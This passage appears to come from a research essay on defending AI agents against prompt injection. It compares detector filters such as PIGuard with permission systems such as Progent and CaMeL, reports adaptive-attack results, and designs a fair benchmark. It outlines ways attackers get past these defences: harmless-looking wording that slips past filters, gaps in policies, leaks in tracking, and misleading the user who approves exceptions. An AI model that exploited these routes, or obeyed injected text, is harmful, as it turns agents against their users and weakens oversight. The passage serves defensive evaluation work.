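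Evading one layer can make an attack weaker against another. When Ma and colleagues gave their automated attacker extra information about PIGuard, including its scores, the attacker's success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. They think it focused on getting past the filter and wrote injections that were less persuasive to the agent. Narisetty and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their own test, where disguising the attack to get past Progent seems to have made the agent less likely to obey it. Both results come from attackers with limited skill or few attempts. A stronger attacker would search for text that both gets past the defense and persuades the agent.

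A detector is safest when it can only add restrictions, for instance by requiring a second approval for a payment that the rules already allow. If it misses an attack, the rules still apply. Letting the detector waive a rule, for instance by skipping the user's approval whenever a message looks harmless, is riskier. This would reduce tiresome requests, but it would put the detector back in the trusted computing base, and an attacker who evaded it would no longer have to get past the user.

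### A fair comparison

A decisive test would run both kinds of control on the same tasks, against the same adaptive attacker, and measure how much useful work each one allows. AutoDojo comes closest, but its attacker is too weak to show what an expert could do. Testers should know each design in full and be paid for successful attacks. They would look for harmless-looking wording that gets past a filter. Against CaMeL, they would look for gaps in the policies, leaks in the tracking and ways to mislead the user who approves exceptions. Using the same attack text on both defences would be unfair, because text written to fool a filter may have no effect on a permission check.

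Many of the tasks should require the agent to change its plan, since few in AgentDojo do. The measure of usefulness should include the cost of running the defence, the hours people spend writing policies, and the number of times the system interrupts the user. Narisetty and colleagues propose counting approval requests for this reason. Real users should answer those requests, because a simulated user who never gets tired would make CaMeL look better than it is.

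To compare controls against malware, a company could give similar groups of employees a learned detector, an allow-list with sandboxing, or both. Testers would try to get disguised but harmless programs to run and reach a marked file, while the company recorded how much working time each group lost to blocked software. If the allow-list stopped nearly all the test programs and each employee lost ten minutes a month, the company would have little reason to rely on a detector against malware. If employees lost an hour a day, many would look for ways around the allow-list.

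Testers of combined defences should report how often both layers miss the same attack, along with each layer's own miss rate. They should then let the attacker see the results and try again, because the second round would show how much of the apparent protection came from stopping attacks that a well-informed attacker would not have sent.
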